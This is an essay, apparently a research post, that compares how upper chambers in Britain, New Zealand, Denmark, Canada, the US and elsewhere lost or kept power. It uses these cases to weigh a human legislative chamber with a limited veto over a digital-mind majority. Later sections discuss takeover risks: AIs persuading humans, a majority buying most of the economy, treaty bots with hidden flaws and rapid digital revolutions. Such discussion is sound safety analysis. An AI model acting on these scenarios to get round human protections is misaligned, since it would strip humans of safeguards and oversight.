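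Schiller and Stewart are more skeptical. They compare senators from ten states before 1913 with senators from the same states since 1993, and find that the later group introduced fewer bills and showed no sign of being more responsive. This evidence is weaker because much else changed in those eighty years and many of the early bills granted pensions to individuals. *Building a Record* (Carson, Madonna and colleagues, 2025) covers only 1905 to 1925, and finds that senators did change how they used amendments to take public positions.

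Senators probably did begin to follow voters more closely after the Seventeenth Amendment introduced direct elections. Whether the states lost power depends on whether "state" means the government or the people. State governments lost a share in national lawmaking, but the people of Delaware or Wyoming kept the same weight in the Senate and gained a direct say in how senators used it. Zywicki thinks the amendment removed a barrier to federal growth, although he concedes that its effect is hard to separate from that of the federal income tax, which arrived in the same year. Later presidents faced a Senate that could claim to speak for voters, which the House of Lords could not.

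### Removing the hereditary peers

Britain also changed who sat in its upper chamber, nearly ninety years after limiting the chamber's powers. The House of Lords Act 1999 removed more than 600 hereditary peers, leaving mainly life peers, whom governments appoint. To get the bill through without a long fight, the government let 92 hereditary peers stay until a later reform. When one died, another hereditary peer took the seat through a by-election. One by-election in 2016 had seven candidates and three voters.

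The temporary arrangement lasted more than 26 years, until a new act ended the remaining hereditary seats in the House of Lords on April 29, 2026. The act had received royal assent on March 18. The House of Lords Library counted 85 hereditary members in March, including 44 Conservatives and four Labour members. In another concession by the Labour government, 29 of the 85, including 15 Conservatives, received life peerages so that they could stay or return.

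These changes may have strengthened the Lords. The political scientist Meg Russell has argued that peers challenged governments with more confidence after 1999 because no party had a majority any longer and members were less embarrassed about how they had gained their seats. The acts of 1911 and 1949 still limit peers to delaying legislation.

More changes to the House of Lords may follow. In June 2026 Andy Burnham, who has since become prime minister, said he wanted a smaller chamber and eventually a senate representing the regions (Mahmood 2026, *Andy Burnham says he won’t hold back on early changes*). In October Mortimer interviewed Carmen Smith, the youngest member of the Lords, about her own bill to replace the chamber (Mortimer 2026, *The Plaid Cymru Baroness Holding Burnham’s Feet to the Fire*).

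### Chambers that voted for their own abolition

New Zealand's upper house, the Legislative Council, could amend or reject bills, but governments chose its members. In 1891 it obstructed a new Liberal government. The governor refused to appoint more Liberals until the British government ordered him to cooperate. NZHistory's *Legislative Council abolished* explains that governments then used seven-year appointments to the Council mainly to reward loyal members of the lower house.

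Sidney Holland, who led the opposition National Party, proposed abolishing the Council in 1947. The Labour government answered that New Zealand might lack the legal power to do it, because an old British law protected the two-chamber system. The government then obtained that power from London but did not use it. Te Ara's *Abolition of the Legislative Council* (2009) suggests that Labour hesitated to ask its own councillors to vote to abolish their own seats.

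After Sidney Holland won New Zealand's 1949 election, he appointed 29 new members to the Legislative Council, all of whom had promised to vote for its abolition. The opposition called them the "suicide squad". On August 15, 1950, the Council approved the abolition bill in principle by 27 votes to 20. Papers Past's *Upper House* reported the next day that every new member present voted for it and every older member present voted against it, regardless of party. The Council met for the last time on December 1.

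Two years later a committee recommended a new senate of 32 party nominees that could delay laws for two months. The government ignored it, and New Zealand has had one chamber ever since.

Asquith only had to threaten new appointments, while Holland made them. The method failed in New South Wales, where the premier Jack Lang added 25 members to the upper house in 1925 to vote for its abolition. Some members of his own party deserted him, and the bill was defeated early the next year.

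Denmark's upper chamber, the Landsting, protected landowners against the popular house, the Folketing, for decades. The constitution of 1866 gave the largest taxpayers extra votes in Landsting elections. The reform of 1915 ended this privilege but kept indirect elections and a voting age of 35. The Social Democrats campaigned for years to abolish the chamber, and in 1936 they and their allies won a majority in it without having to pack it.

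Some Social Democrats then saw less need for haste. *Social Democracy and the Danish Constitution* (Grelle, 2009) reports that they thought the Landsting could no longer obstruct them and might one day restrain a conservative government. Thorvald Stauning, the prime minister, kept the party's promise and put a new constitution to the voters in 1939. It won 966,000 votes to 86,000 but failed because an amendment needed the support of 45 percent of eligible voters, and it got 44.5 percent. The Liberal Party, which opposed the plan, had told its supporters not to vote.

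By 1953 all the main parties had agreed on a single chamber, and the Landsting voted overwhelmingly to abolish itself. The new constitution also lowered the voting age and let women inherit the throne. It passed with the votes of 45.76 percent of the electorate, fewer than 20,000 votes above the threshold.

Marcus (1953), in *Die dänische Verfassung vom 5. Juni 1953*, attributes the abolition of Denmark's upper chamber, the Landsting, mainly to its having had the same political makeup as the Folketing since 1936, so that it no longer slowed anything down. The Danes replaced it with a rule that lets a minority in the Folketing appeal to the public but not block a law by itself. One third of the members can send most bills to a referendum, where a bill fails if most voters oppose it and those opponents make up at least 30 percent of the electorate.

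### The restraint of Canada's Senate

Canada's constitution of 1867 requires the Senate's consent to every bill. It also gives equal weight to four regions, with 24 seats each: Ontario, Quebec, the three Maritime provinces and the four western provinces. Newfoundland and the northern territories have nine more. Yet the Senate has rejected very few government bills. Prime ministers choose its members, who may serve until they are 75, and these unelected senators have rarely wanted to defy the elected house for long.

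In 1990 Liberal senators in Canada held up a new sales tax that Brian Mulroney's Conservative government had passed through the House of Commons. Mulroney appointed eight extra senators under a constitutional clause that no earlier government had managed to use, and the tax passed that December. The constitution allows at most eight extra senators, so Mulroney could succeed only because his party was already close to a majority in the Senate. The British and New Zealand governments faced no such limit on appointments to their upper chambers.

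Stephen Harper's government wanted provinces to hold votes on whom the prime minister should appoint to Canada's Senate, and wanted senators to serve fixed terms. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada advised that Parliament could not make either change alone. Each needed the consent of at least seven of the ten provinces, together having at least half the population, and abolishing the Senate needed the consent of all ten.

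The Court reasoned that elected senators would have a popular mandate and would feel free to use their formal powers. This would turn a chamber that reviews laws into a rival of the House of Commons. The constitution therefore protects the Senate's restraint in using its powers as well as its distribution of seats. As a result, the Senate is very hard to abolish and almost as hard to reform so that it serves small provinces.

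### Chambers that held on

The US Senate has become more powerful without any amendment. The *filibuster*, the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate, is not in the Constitution. It developed because the Senate had no rule for closing a debate until 1917, when it adopted one requiring the votes of two thirds of the senators voting. The present threshold of 60 votes dates from 1975. Schiller and Stewart find no direct link between the popular election of senators, introduced in 1913, and the 1917 rule, but they note that filibusters have become more common since then.

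The filibuster greatly strengthens small states if they act together. At the 2020 census the 21 smallest states had 11 percent of the population of the fifty states, and they elect 42 senators, one more than a filibuster needs. But it is usually the minority party that uses the filibuster. A simple majority of senators can change the rule, and majorities ended the filibuster for most appointments in 2013 and for Supreme Court justices in 2017. During a government shutdown in 2025, President Trump urged Republican senators to end it for laws too, but they did not. A senator who votes to abolish the filibuster gains power now but loses power as soon as the other party has a majority.

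Ireland and Italy came much closer to weakening their upper chambers. The Irish Senate has 60 members and can delay ordinary bills by only 90 days. In 2013 Enda Kenny's government proposed to abolish it, partly to save money. Both houses passed the bill, but 51.7 percent of voters rejected it in a referendum with a turnout of 39 percent.

An earlier Irish Senate was abolished in 1936 without a referendum. It too could only delay bills, and at the time the government could amend the constitution by ordinary law. When the Senate rejected a bill for its own abolition, Éamon de Valera's government waited out the delay and then abolished it.

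In Italy the Senate has the same power over laws as the lower house, and either house can bring down the government. Matteo Renzi's government proposed to cut the Senate from 315 elected members to 100, mostly regional councillors and mayors, and to remove its power to bring down governments. The Senate itself approved the proposal, but voters rejected it in December 2016 by 59 percent to 41. Renzi had promised to resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of the Senate. In 2020 Italians voted by a large majority to cut the Senate to 200 elected members without changing its powers.

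### What the survivors have in common

Many of these chambers had a veto over their own reform but did not use it. The Lords gave in to a threat, new members outvoted the old ones in New Zealand, and senators in Ireland and Italy followed their parties. A veto has worked better when someone outside the chamber held it. Ireland is the closest thing to a fair test, because it abolished one weak senate when the government could act alone and kept another when voters had to agree. But the two attempts were 77 years apart, and a small swing in the 2013 vote would have reversed the second result.

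Electing a chamber's members seems to do more to protect its use of its powers than to protect it from abolition. Canada's senators are unelected and secure, but they seldom resist the House of Commons. Denmark's Landsting was abolished even though its members had at least an indirect mandate.

Party interest explains more of the cases. The Conservatives always controlled the old House of Lords, so Liberals and later Labour had a lasting reason to weaken it. Control of the US Senate changes often enough for both parties to value its powers. The Danish case fits less well, since the Social Democrats abolished a chamber soon after they had learned to win it. They had promised abolition for too long to change their minds easily.

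An upper chamber that controls something the majority needs can also lose power by withholding it. The House of Lords refused a budget in 1909, the government won the elections that followed, and the Lords lost their veto. The Australian Senate kept its power over budgets after the crisis of 1975. The opposition had used that power to block the budget, and after winning the election it had no reason to give it up.

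Fewer than a dozen cases are too few to show which of these four explanations matters most, particularly because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, the chambers that governments could pack were also the ones without an elected mandate. The cases also probably make upper chambers look less secure than they are, because historians remember dramatic conflicts better than the many years in which nobody tried to reform a chamber. They do show that particular protections sometimes fail. Where the government can appoint as many members as it likes, the chamber's veto has failed often enough that it should not be relied on.

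Britain, New Zealand and Denmark are not federations, and their upper chambers did not represent member states. But a senate that represents states equally can also lose power. Venezuela, a federation at least in name, had a Senate with two elected members from each state and a few others. In 1999 Hugo Chávez called an assembly to write a new constitution, although the existing one did not provide for such an assembly. The new constitution, which voters approved that December, replaced the two chambers with one.

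## Whether compact reasoning supports a human chamber

Venezuela's states lost their equal seats in 1999 to a majority that wrote a new constitution. A human chamber would face the same danger, so humans would want the majority to feel bound by it, whatever the text said. Defenders of the American Senate have an argument for that kind of obligation, the compact argument. With humans and digital minds as the parties, it would run as follows:

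1. Humans governed themselves before any digital mind existed.
2. They could have refused to share political power with digital minds.
3. They agreed to share it only if a human chamber kept a veto.
4. Digital minds accepted these terms, which also bind the minds that come after them.
5. So digital minds still owe humans the chamber, however small a minority humans become.

### Humans as the founding party

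Delaware's claim to equal representation in 1787 came from having its own government, which could tell its delegates what to refuse, not from being older than Pennsylvania. Humans clearly came before digital minds, which *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes as still largely hypothetical, but humanity has nearly 200 governments and no common one. Any real agreement would probably come country by country, and a human chamber in Japan would not bind digital minds running on servers in Iceland.

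Humans can also still refuse. In *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Alexander and Caviola (2026) point out that bans on AI personhood in four American states have changed little so far, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. The bans' main effect is to stop judges from recognizing such rights. Alexander and Caviola oppose these broad bans but suggest that a ban on AI voting alone would better address the worry that one company could mass-produce voters.

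Refusing to share power has a different effect if digital minds already exist. Pennsylvania would have gone on governing itself if Delaware had stayed out of the Union, but digital minds already living in human data centers would remain under human rule if humans refused them the vote. That refusal would be much closer to ruling a colony than to declining a partnership.

Humans may also have no right to make this refusal. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that someone is a full member of society if they have a sense of justice and a conception of what is worth pursuing in life. They argue that an AI could have both without being conscious, and would then be a person with political claims of its own. If they are right, humans cannot demand concessions for admitting such a person, just as a jailer cannot demand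 them for releasing a prisoner he has no right to hold. They don't conclude that artificial persons must have exactly the rights humans have. Persons who can split, merge and restore themselves from backups may need different rules. But any difference would have to be justified by one of these facts, not by the power to keep someone out.

Refusing to create digital minds wrongs none of them, so humans' bargaining position is easiest to justify before any exist. Humans could announce that they will create digital persons only under a constitution with a human chamber. If a digital mind later complained, humans could reply that it would otherwise not have existed.

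*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers a similar excuse in the story of Emma, an emulated person whom a company deceives, confines and reshapes to make her safe and useful. The company replies that her life is good on the whole and that it would not have made her otherwise. The paper answers with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Someone who helped a colleague get a large pay increase may not punch her in the nose later, even if the raise benefited her more than the punch harmed her. Likewise, parents who have a child only on the condition that the child obey them for life gain no right to that obedience. A limited veto is far milder than what happens to Emma and may be fair, but having created those subject to it does not make it fair.

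The parties to a compact also need something to exchange. In 1787, large and small states needed each other and expected that to continue. Rawls thought that justice arises among people who are roughly equal in power and who gain from cooperating when resources are limited. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that these conditions would hold between humans and artificial persons, who could copy themselves easily, last indefinitely and perhaps manage without human help. Early digital minds would depend on people to run the power plants and chip factories, but people could later come to depend on them.

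A bargain based on relative strength would therefore favor humans at first and stop protecting them when they most needed it. Shulman and Bostrom note that some contract theories of justice would entitle humans to a large share while humans hold most of the power. They also warn that weighting claims by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". If humans relied on that principle while they were stronger, they could not consistently object when more powerful digital minds later relied on it too.

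### Who could consent for digital minds

Today's AI systems would be poor signatories to a compact on behalf of later ones. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call current language models "deeply inconstant" because their moral understanding does not yet translate into steady conduct. A promise means little from a system that may take the opposite view tomorrow. Even a steadier system would lack the authority to sign for later ones. The delegates of 1787 carried instructions from their legislatures, and conventions in each state then voted on the result. The AI signatory would have been trained and selected by humans, and no later system would have chosen it.

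A signatory's own copies are an exception. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of an AI may share responsibilities, much as people answer today for what they did years ago. A copy would remember making the promise, so Jefferson's complaint that the dead cannot bind the living would not apply to it. An agreement could therefore bind a line of copies more firmly than Delaware's 1787 ratification of the Constitution binds anyone there today. But it would not bind a mind trained from scratch, so anyone who wanted voters free of the agreement could train new ones.

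AI developers could also design AIs that agree to a human chamber. Philosophers dispute a more extreme version of this, designing AIs that want to serve. Petersen defends it in *The ethics of robot servitude*. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that it would violate the autonomy of any AI with moral status. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry especially about human-grade AIs that cheerfully want to sacrifice themselves for their creators. Accepting a human veto over a few laws is much less demanding than servitude, so someone could agree with Bales and still allow designing AIs to accept one.

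Shulman and Bostrom offer a reasonable defense of the milder design. Parents who leave a child's genes alone have a natural default, but a programmer has no neutral setting and must give a new mind some preferences. They add that respect for the interests of the older human population could be a "light touch" preference that causes the mind no inner conflict. This may well show that makers are allowed to instill the preference, but the preference is still not consent, since the same makers could have produced agreement to almost any terms. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* makes a stronger objection to cases like Emma's, where consent depends on earlier deception and manipulation.

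Digital minds' statements about themselves may also be unreliable, and a mind that denies having any interests can hardly negotiate over them. The median forecast in Caviola and Saad's survey was that 11.5 percent of digital minds would systematically and falsely deny having experiences.

A better substitute for consent is to ask which terms later minds would endorse if they could judge fairly. Rawls imagined people choosing rules for a society without knowing which position in it they would occupy. In a world of 8 billion humans and 800 billion digital minds, such a chooser would have about 1 chance in 101 of being human. Someone who cared only about the average outcome would give humans little thought. Someone who wanted to rule out disasters would insist that the majority could not starve or dispossess the minority, and that no human owner could delete or abuse a digital mind. Neither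 chooser has an obvious reason to give 1 percent of the population a veto over every law.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that humans can imagine the standpoint of an artificial person, which may have no inner life. They think an AI trained on an enormous body of human writing could probably reason about the human standpoint far better than humans could reason about the AI's. Human guesses about what such a mind would accept therefore deserve only modest confidence. The approach still gives some support to a narrow veto with matching protection for digital minds. But it is no longer an argument from a compact, because the chooser gives no weight to who existed first or who could have refused.

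### Joining on terms already set

A defender of the compact can reply that the test is too strict. Thirty-seven states joined the United States on terms that others had already written, and everyone born in Delaware since 1787 has lived under the Senate without first agreeing to it. The defender can argue that if a constitution can bind all these people, it can also bind digital minds.

The new states, however, joined on equal or favorable terms. Wyoming received as many senators as New York. Digital minds would enter with far less weight per head than humans, the founding party. Elbridge Gerry wanted such terms for the western states, but the Convention refused.

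The reply shows that a lack of consent is not a special defect of the human chamber, but only by giving up consent as the test for every constitution. The rules then need some other basis for being fair to the people who live under them, and the compact argument does not provide one.

The compact argument still holds where people have relied on a promise. Suppose that in 2060 an all-human electorate votes to share power because the constitution guarantees a human chamber, and the digital minds of the time freely accept. The humans have given up something they cannot take back, so a digital majority that abolished the chamber in 2061 would cheat living people who had relied on the guarantee. By 2160, assuming ordinary human lifespans, almost everyone who made that exchange would be dead, and their great-grandchildren would have given up nothing. This kind of reliance therefore supports a guarantee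 for roughly a human lifetime, but not a permanent one.

### Protecting a small minority with costly needs

The case for protecting a vulnerable minority does not depend on which parties signed a compact. Madison complained that the small states of 1787 had no common interest for the majority to attack. Humans would have several, since they need food, breathable air and a good deal of space, and they cannot move to cheaper hardware. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. On those figures, a human would use as much energy as 120 digital minds. Even a majority with no ill will toward humans could conclude that in a shortage the energy should go to digital minds instead.

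Shulman and Bostrom compare humans in this position to minorities that societies already support at some expense, including the elderly, the disabled and the British royal family. Their preferred compromise would give 99.99 percent of resources to digital minds that can benefit from them very efficiently, and 0.01 percent to humans. Humans might still do extremely well, since their share would exceed everything they now have if total wealth were more than 10,000 times today's.

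That arithmetic also weakens the case for a fixed share of power, because humans may be able to prosper without one. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* compares humans to European aristocrats during the industrial revolution. The aristocrats lost their dominance as a class, but many stayed rich or got richer because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. But they kept their property under laws that also protected the new industrialists, and they needed the same food and land as everyone else. Digital minds might have less reason to maintain laws that mainly protect humans. The example suggests that humans need secure holdings more than they need half of a legislature, though it does not show that their holdings would be secure.

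A general veto would also protect whatever arrangements existed when the chamber opened, including any mistreatment of digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman observe that current AI training would be extremely unethical if its subjects were human, because it involves frequent killing and replacement, manipulation, and no informed consent. If digital minds could vote while the law still allowed owners to delete them, a human chamber could use its veto to keep that law in force indefinitely. Before the Civil War, the US Senate similarly blocked every antislavery measure that the House passed.

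One remedy is to settle basic rights before the veto begins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. But it warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Property rights that free digital workers from an employer can also let them buy most of the economy over time. This is a reason to protect specific human interests directly, because withholding the rights that prevent abuse would protect humans but do far too much harm to digital minds.

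### Published alternatives

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider a related problem in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative note from the research organization Forethought. They imagine that the first project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work, becomes a world government in practice. If that is a serious possibility, they argue, a coalition of democratic countries should run the project, with voting power fixed in advance and weighted by population.

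Fixing each country's votes would stop any country from seizing power by multiplying its citizens, digital or biological. Weighting the votes would avoid a rule of one vote per country, which would give about 100 small countries each at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate. Suppose one country has 300 million people and three votes, and another has 100 million people and one vote. If the smaller country grows to 30 billion people by adding digital citizens, each of its people will have 1/300 of the voting power of someone in the other country.

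*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), the forum version of the note, proposes making the arrangement temporary and renegotiating it after a set number of years, as the countries behind the satellite organization Intelsat did. This is nearly the opposite of Article V. It avoids locking in an early mistake, but humans might be much weaker by the time of the renegotiation. The votes also belong to countries, so humans as a group have no guaranteed share. A commenter on the forum objected that fast-growing factions could still take over democracies from within. A country whose voters were 99 percent digital would cast its fixed vote as those voters wished.

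Humans and digital minds could instead have separate jurisdictions. Humans might keep control of Earth while digital minds governed themselves elsewhere. Members of each group could visit and trade with the other but would vote only at home. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly ask whether the two groups might live under something like Rawls's "law of peoples", his principles for relations between societies, and whether a human could opt in to the other group's constitution.

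This arrangement fits the idea of equality among peoples better than a common legislature does, and neither side would need a veto over the other's internal laws. It would do little for digital minds that live with human families or work in human companies. It also depends on the stronger side respecting the border. Bostrom and Shulman expect most future resources to lie in space and warn that a society with access to those resources could grow until the others were powerless against it.

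Shulman and Bostrom would rather rely on the majority's own motives. They suggest creating a supermajority of prosperous digital minds that want to preserve the compromise and would build later generations to want the same. They would also limit mass copying. Bostrom and Shulman add *treaty bots*, AIs that enforce an agreement between parties who do not trust each other. Treaty bots could, for example, protect minority rights, because exact copies of a committed enforcer would all stay committed.

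Both sides could build a treaty bot together and inspect it, but this fails if one side cannot detect a flaw that the other has hidden. The less sophisticated side could instead design the bot alone and let the other inspect it, which works only if the designer can make one capable enough. Humans would probably be the less sophisticated side before long, so they would have to build the bot early, and it could then preserve early mistakes. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an AI with the goal and the power to enforce a constitution, and lists such institutions among the things that could have extremely persistent effects.

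| Arrangement | What it borrows | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, weighted, temporary votes | Seats by population, then frozen, as Gouverneur Morris wanted for the Atlantic states | Weights drift far from population, and humans are weaker when the term ends |
| Separate jurisdictions | Equal standing of countries in the United Nations | The stronger side ignores the border |
| A digital supermajority that supports the compromise | Constitutions that survive because most voters want them | Later minds lose the motive |
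| Treaty bots | Courts and police, without the need to trust each new judge | The bots have hidden flaws or enforce a bad rule forever |
| Limits on copying | The veto of EU members over new members | Someone copies minds on computers that nobody inspects |

### A veto over four subjects

A human chamber could combine parts of these arrangements if it had a veto over only a few subjects. Suppose the 8 billion humans and 800 billion digital minds elect a common house of 500 seats in proportion to population, so that humans hold about five. The common house passes most laws alone. It needs the consent of a human chamber only to change:

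- the share of public revenue reserved for human needs, which starts at 1 percent
- the personal and property rights of humans
- protections for the air, water and farmland that humans depend on
- the chamber's electorate, its powers, or anything on this list

Digital minds can never be property under this constitution. Laws that protect them from deletion, forced work or abuse never need the chamber's consent, even when a human business loses money. Without this exception, the chamber could use its veto over property rights to keep digital minds enslaved.

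Someone has to decide which bills fall on the list, a problem that Franklin's 1787 plan for two voting rules also faced. A court could decide, with each house appointing four judges and those eight choosing a ninth. A bill that closes a polluting chip factory would plainly not need human consent, but one that doubles the factory's permitted pollution near farmland would. The court might find it harder to classify a bill that moves the factory's water supply to a river used by farms.

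Suppose the two houses deadlock over a budget when public revenue is $10,000 trillion a year. The human share is $100 trillion, or $12,500 per person, and the rest comes to about $12,400 for each digital mind. The common house passes a budget that cuts the human share to 0.6 percent, or $7,500 per person, and the human chamber rejects it. The rest of the budget takes effect at once, and the human share stays at 1 percent until the houses agree. The human chamber therefore can't shut down the government, as the Australian Senate threatened to do in 1975, and the common house can't cut off humans' funding by waiting.

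The Swiss rule for budget deadlocks, under which the lower figure applies, would not work here because whoever wanted a cut would get it. Under the proposed rule, a recession still reduces payments to humans automatically, since their share is a percentage of revenue. The rule's weak point is the definition of revenue. If the common house funded most services through fees paid to a digital-only corporation, 1 percent of the remaining taxes might be very little, so the court would have to count those fees as revenue.

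**An attempt to strip the chamber's powers.** The common house might try to delete the fourth item on the list so that it could abolish the chamber by ordinary law. The item covers its own deletion, so deleting it would need human consent. That consent would have to come from both the chamber and human voters in a referendum, because members of several upper chambers have voted to abolish their own seats. The common house might next keep the chamber but give an agency the power to set the human share. The court would have to treat a regulation like a law if it had the same effect.

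The common house could also copy Venezuela and call a convention, elected by one person, one vote, to write a new constitution. Humans would choose about 1 percent of the delegates. The old constitution could ban such a convention, but the ban would matter only if soldiers, officials, treaty bots or enough digital voters were willing to act on it.

Instead of a veto, the human chamber might get a power like that of the House of Lords to delay bills for about a year. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably run thousands of times faster than humans. At 1,000 times human speed, a one-year delay would feel like a thousand years. The digital majority would have centuries to plan around the chamber, and a digital mind harmed by a bad law would wait just as long for relief. Measuring the delay in digital time would be no better, because one digital year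 would last less than nine hours for humans, too little time to read a long bill, let alone debate it.

A delay would therefore give humans little protection while imposing an enormous wait on digital minds. A veto over four subjects avoids most of that wait, because urgent bills on other subjects can pass immediately. On those four subjects, the old rule would stay in force until the chamber approved a new one, so the majority could not win by sending the chamber 10,000 bills in a morning. In an emergency, the common house could pass a temporary measure that expired after 30 days unless the chamber renewed it. Those 30 days would still be 82 years for digital minds at that speed, and the court would have to stop the common house from passing the same measure again every month.

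### Fairness and enforcement

Some objections about fairness would remain even if everyone obeyed this design. Most digital minds would never have agreed to it, and on the listed subjects it would let 1 percent of the population block the other 99 percent. Its protection might also outlast the danger. The short list and the exception for laws against abuse answer these objections in part, because digital minds would control most of the laws they live under. Starting with equal payments to each human and digital mind also helps, but if the digital population grew tenfold while revenue stayed the same, each human would get about ten times as much as each digital mind.

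Even perfectly fair terms would face objections about enforcement, which a better argument about who owes what to whom would not answer. A new convention could ignore the terms, the majority could capture the court, and a treaty bot could contain a hidden flaw. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that powerful AIs might easily persuade humans, in which case the majority could get the chamber's consent without breaking any rule. Their more basic worry is speed. If revolutions came once in every century of digital time, then at 1,000 times human speed they would come about every five weeks, and someone who lived to 80 would have to survive roughly 800 of them.

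Stronger enforcement can make the unfairness worse. A digital majority built to support the chamber would be more reliable than one free to reconsider, and a treaty bot that nobody could switch off would be even more reliable. But either could keep a bad rule in place after both sides regretted it. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them.

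One possible compromise is a guarantee that expires after about one human lifetime, which the promise made in 2060 supports. Both sides could then negotiate again. But digital minds running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 80 years as 80,000, so a guarantee that humans considered temporary would seem almost permanent to the digital majority.
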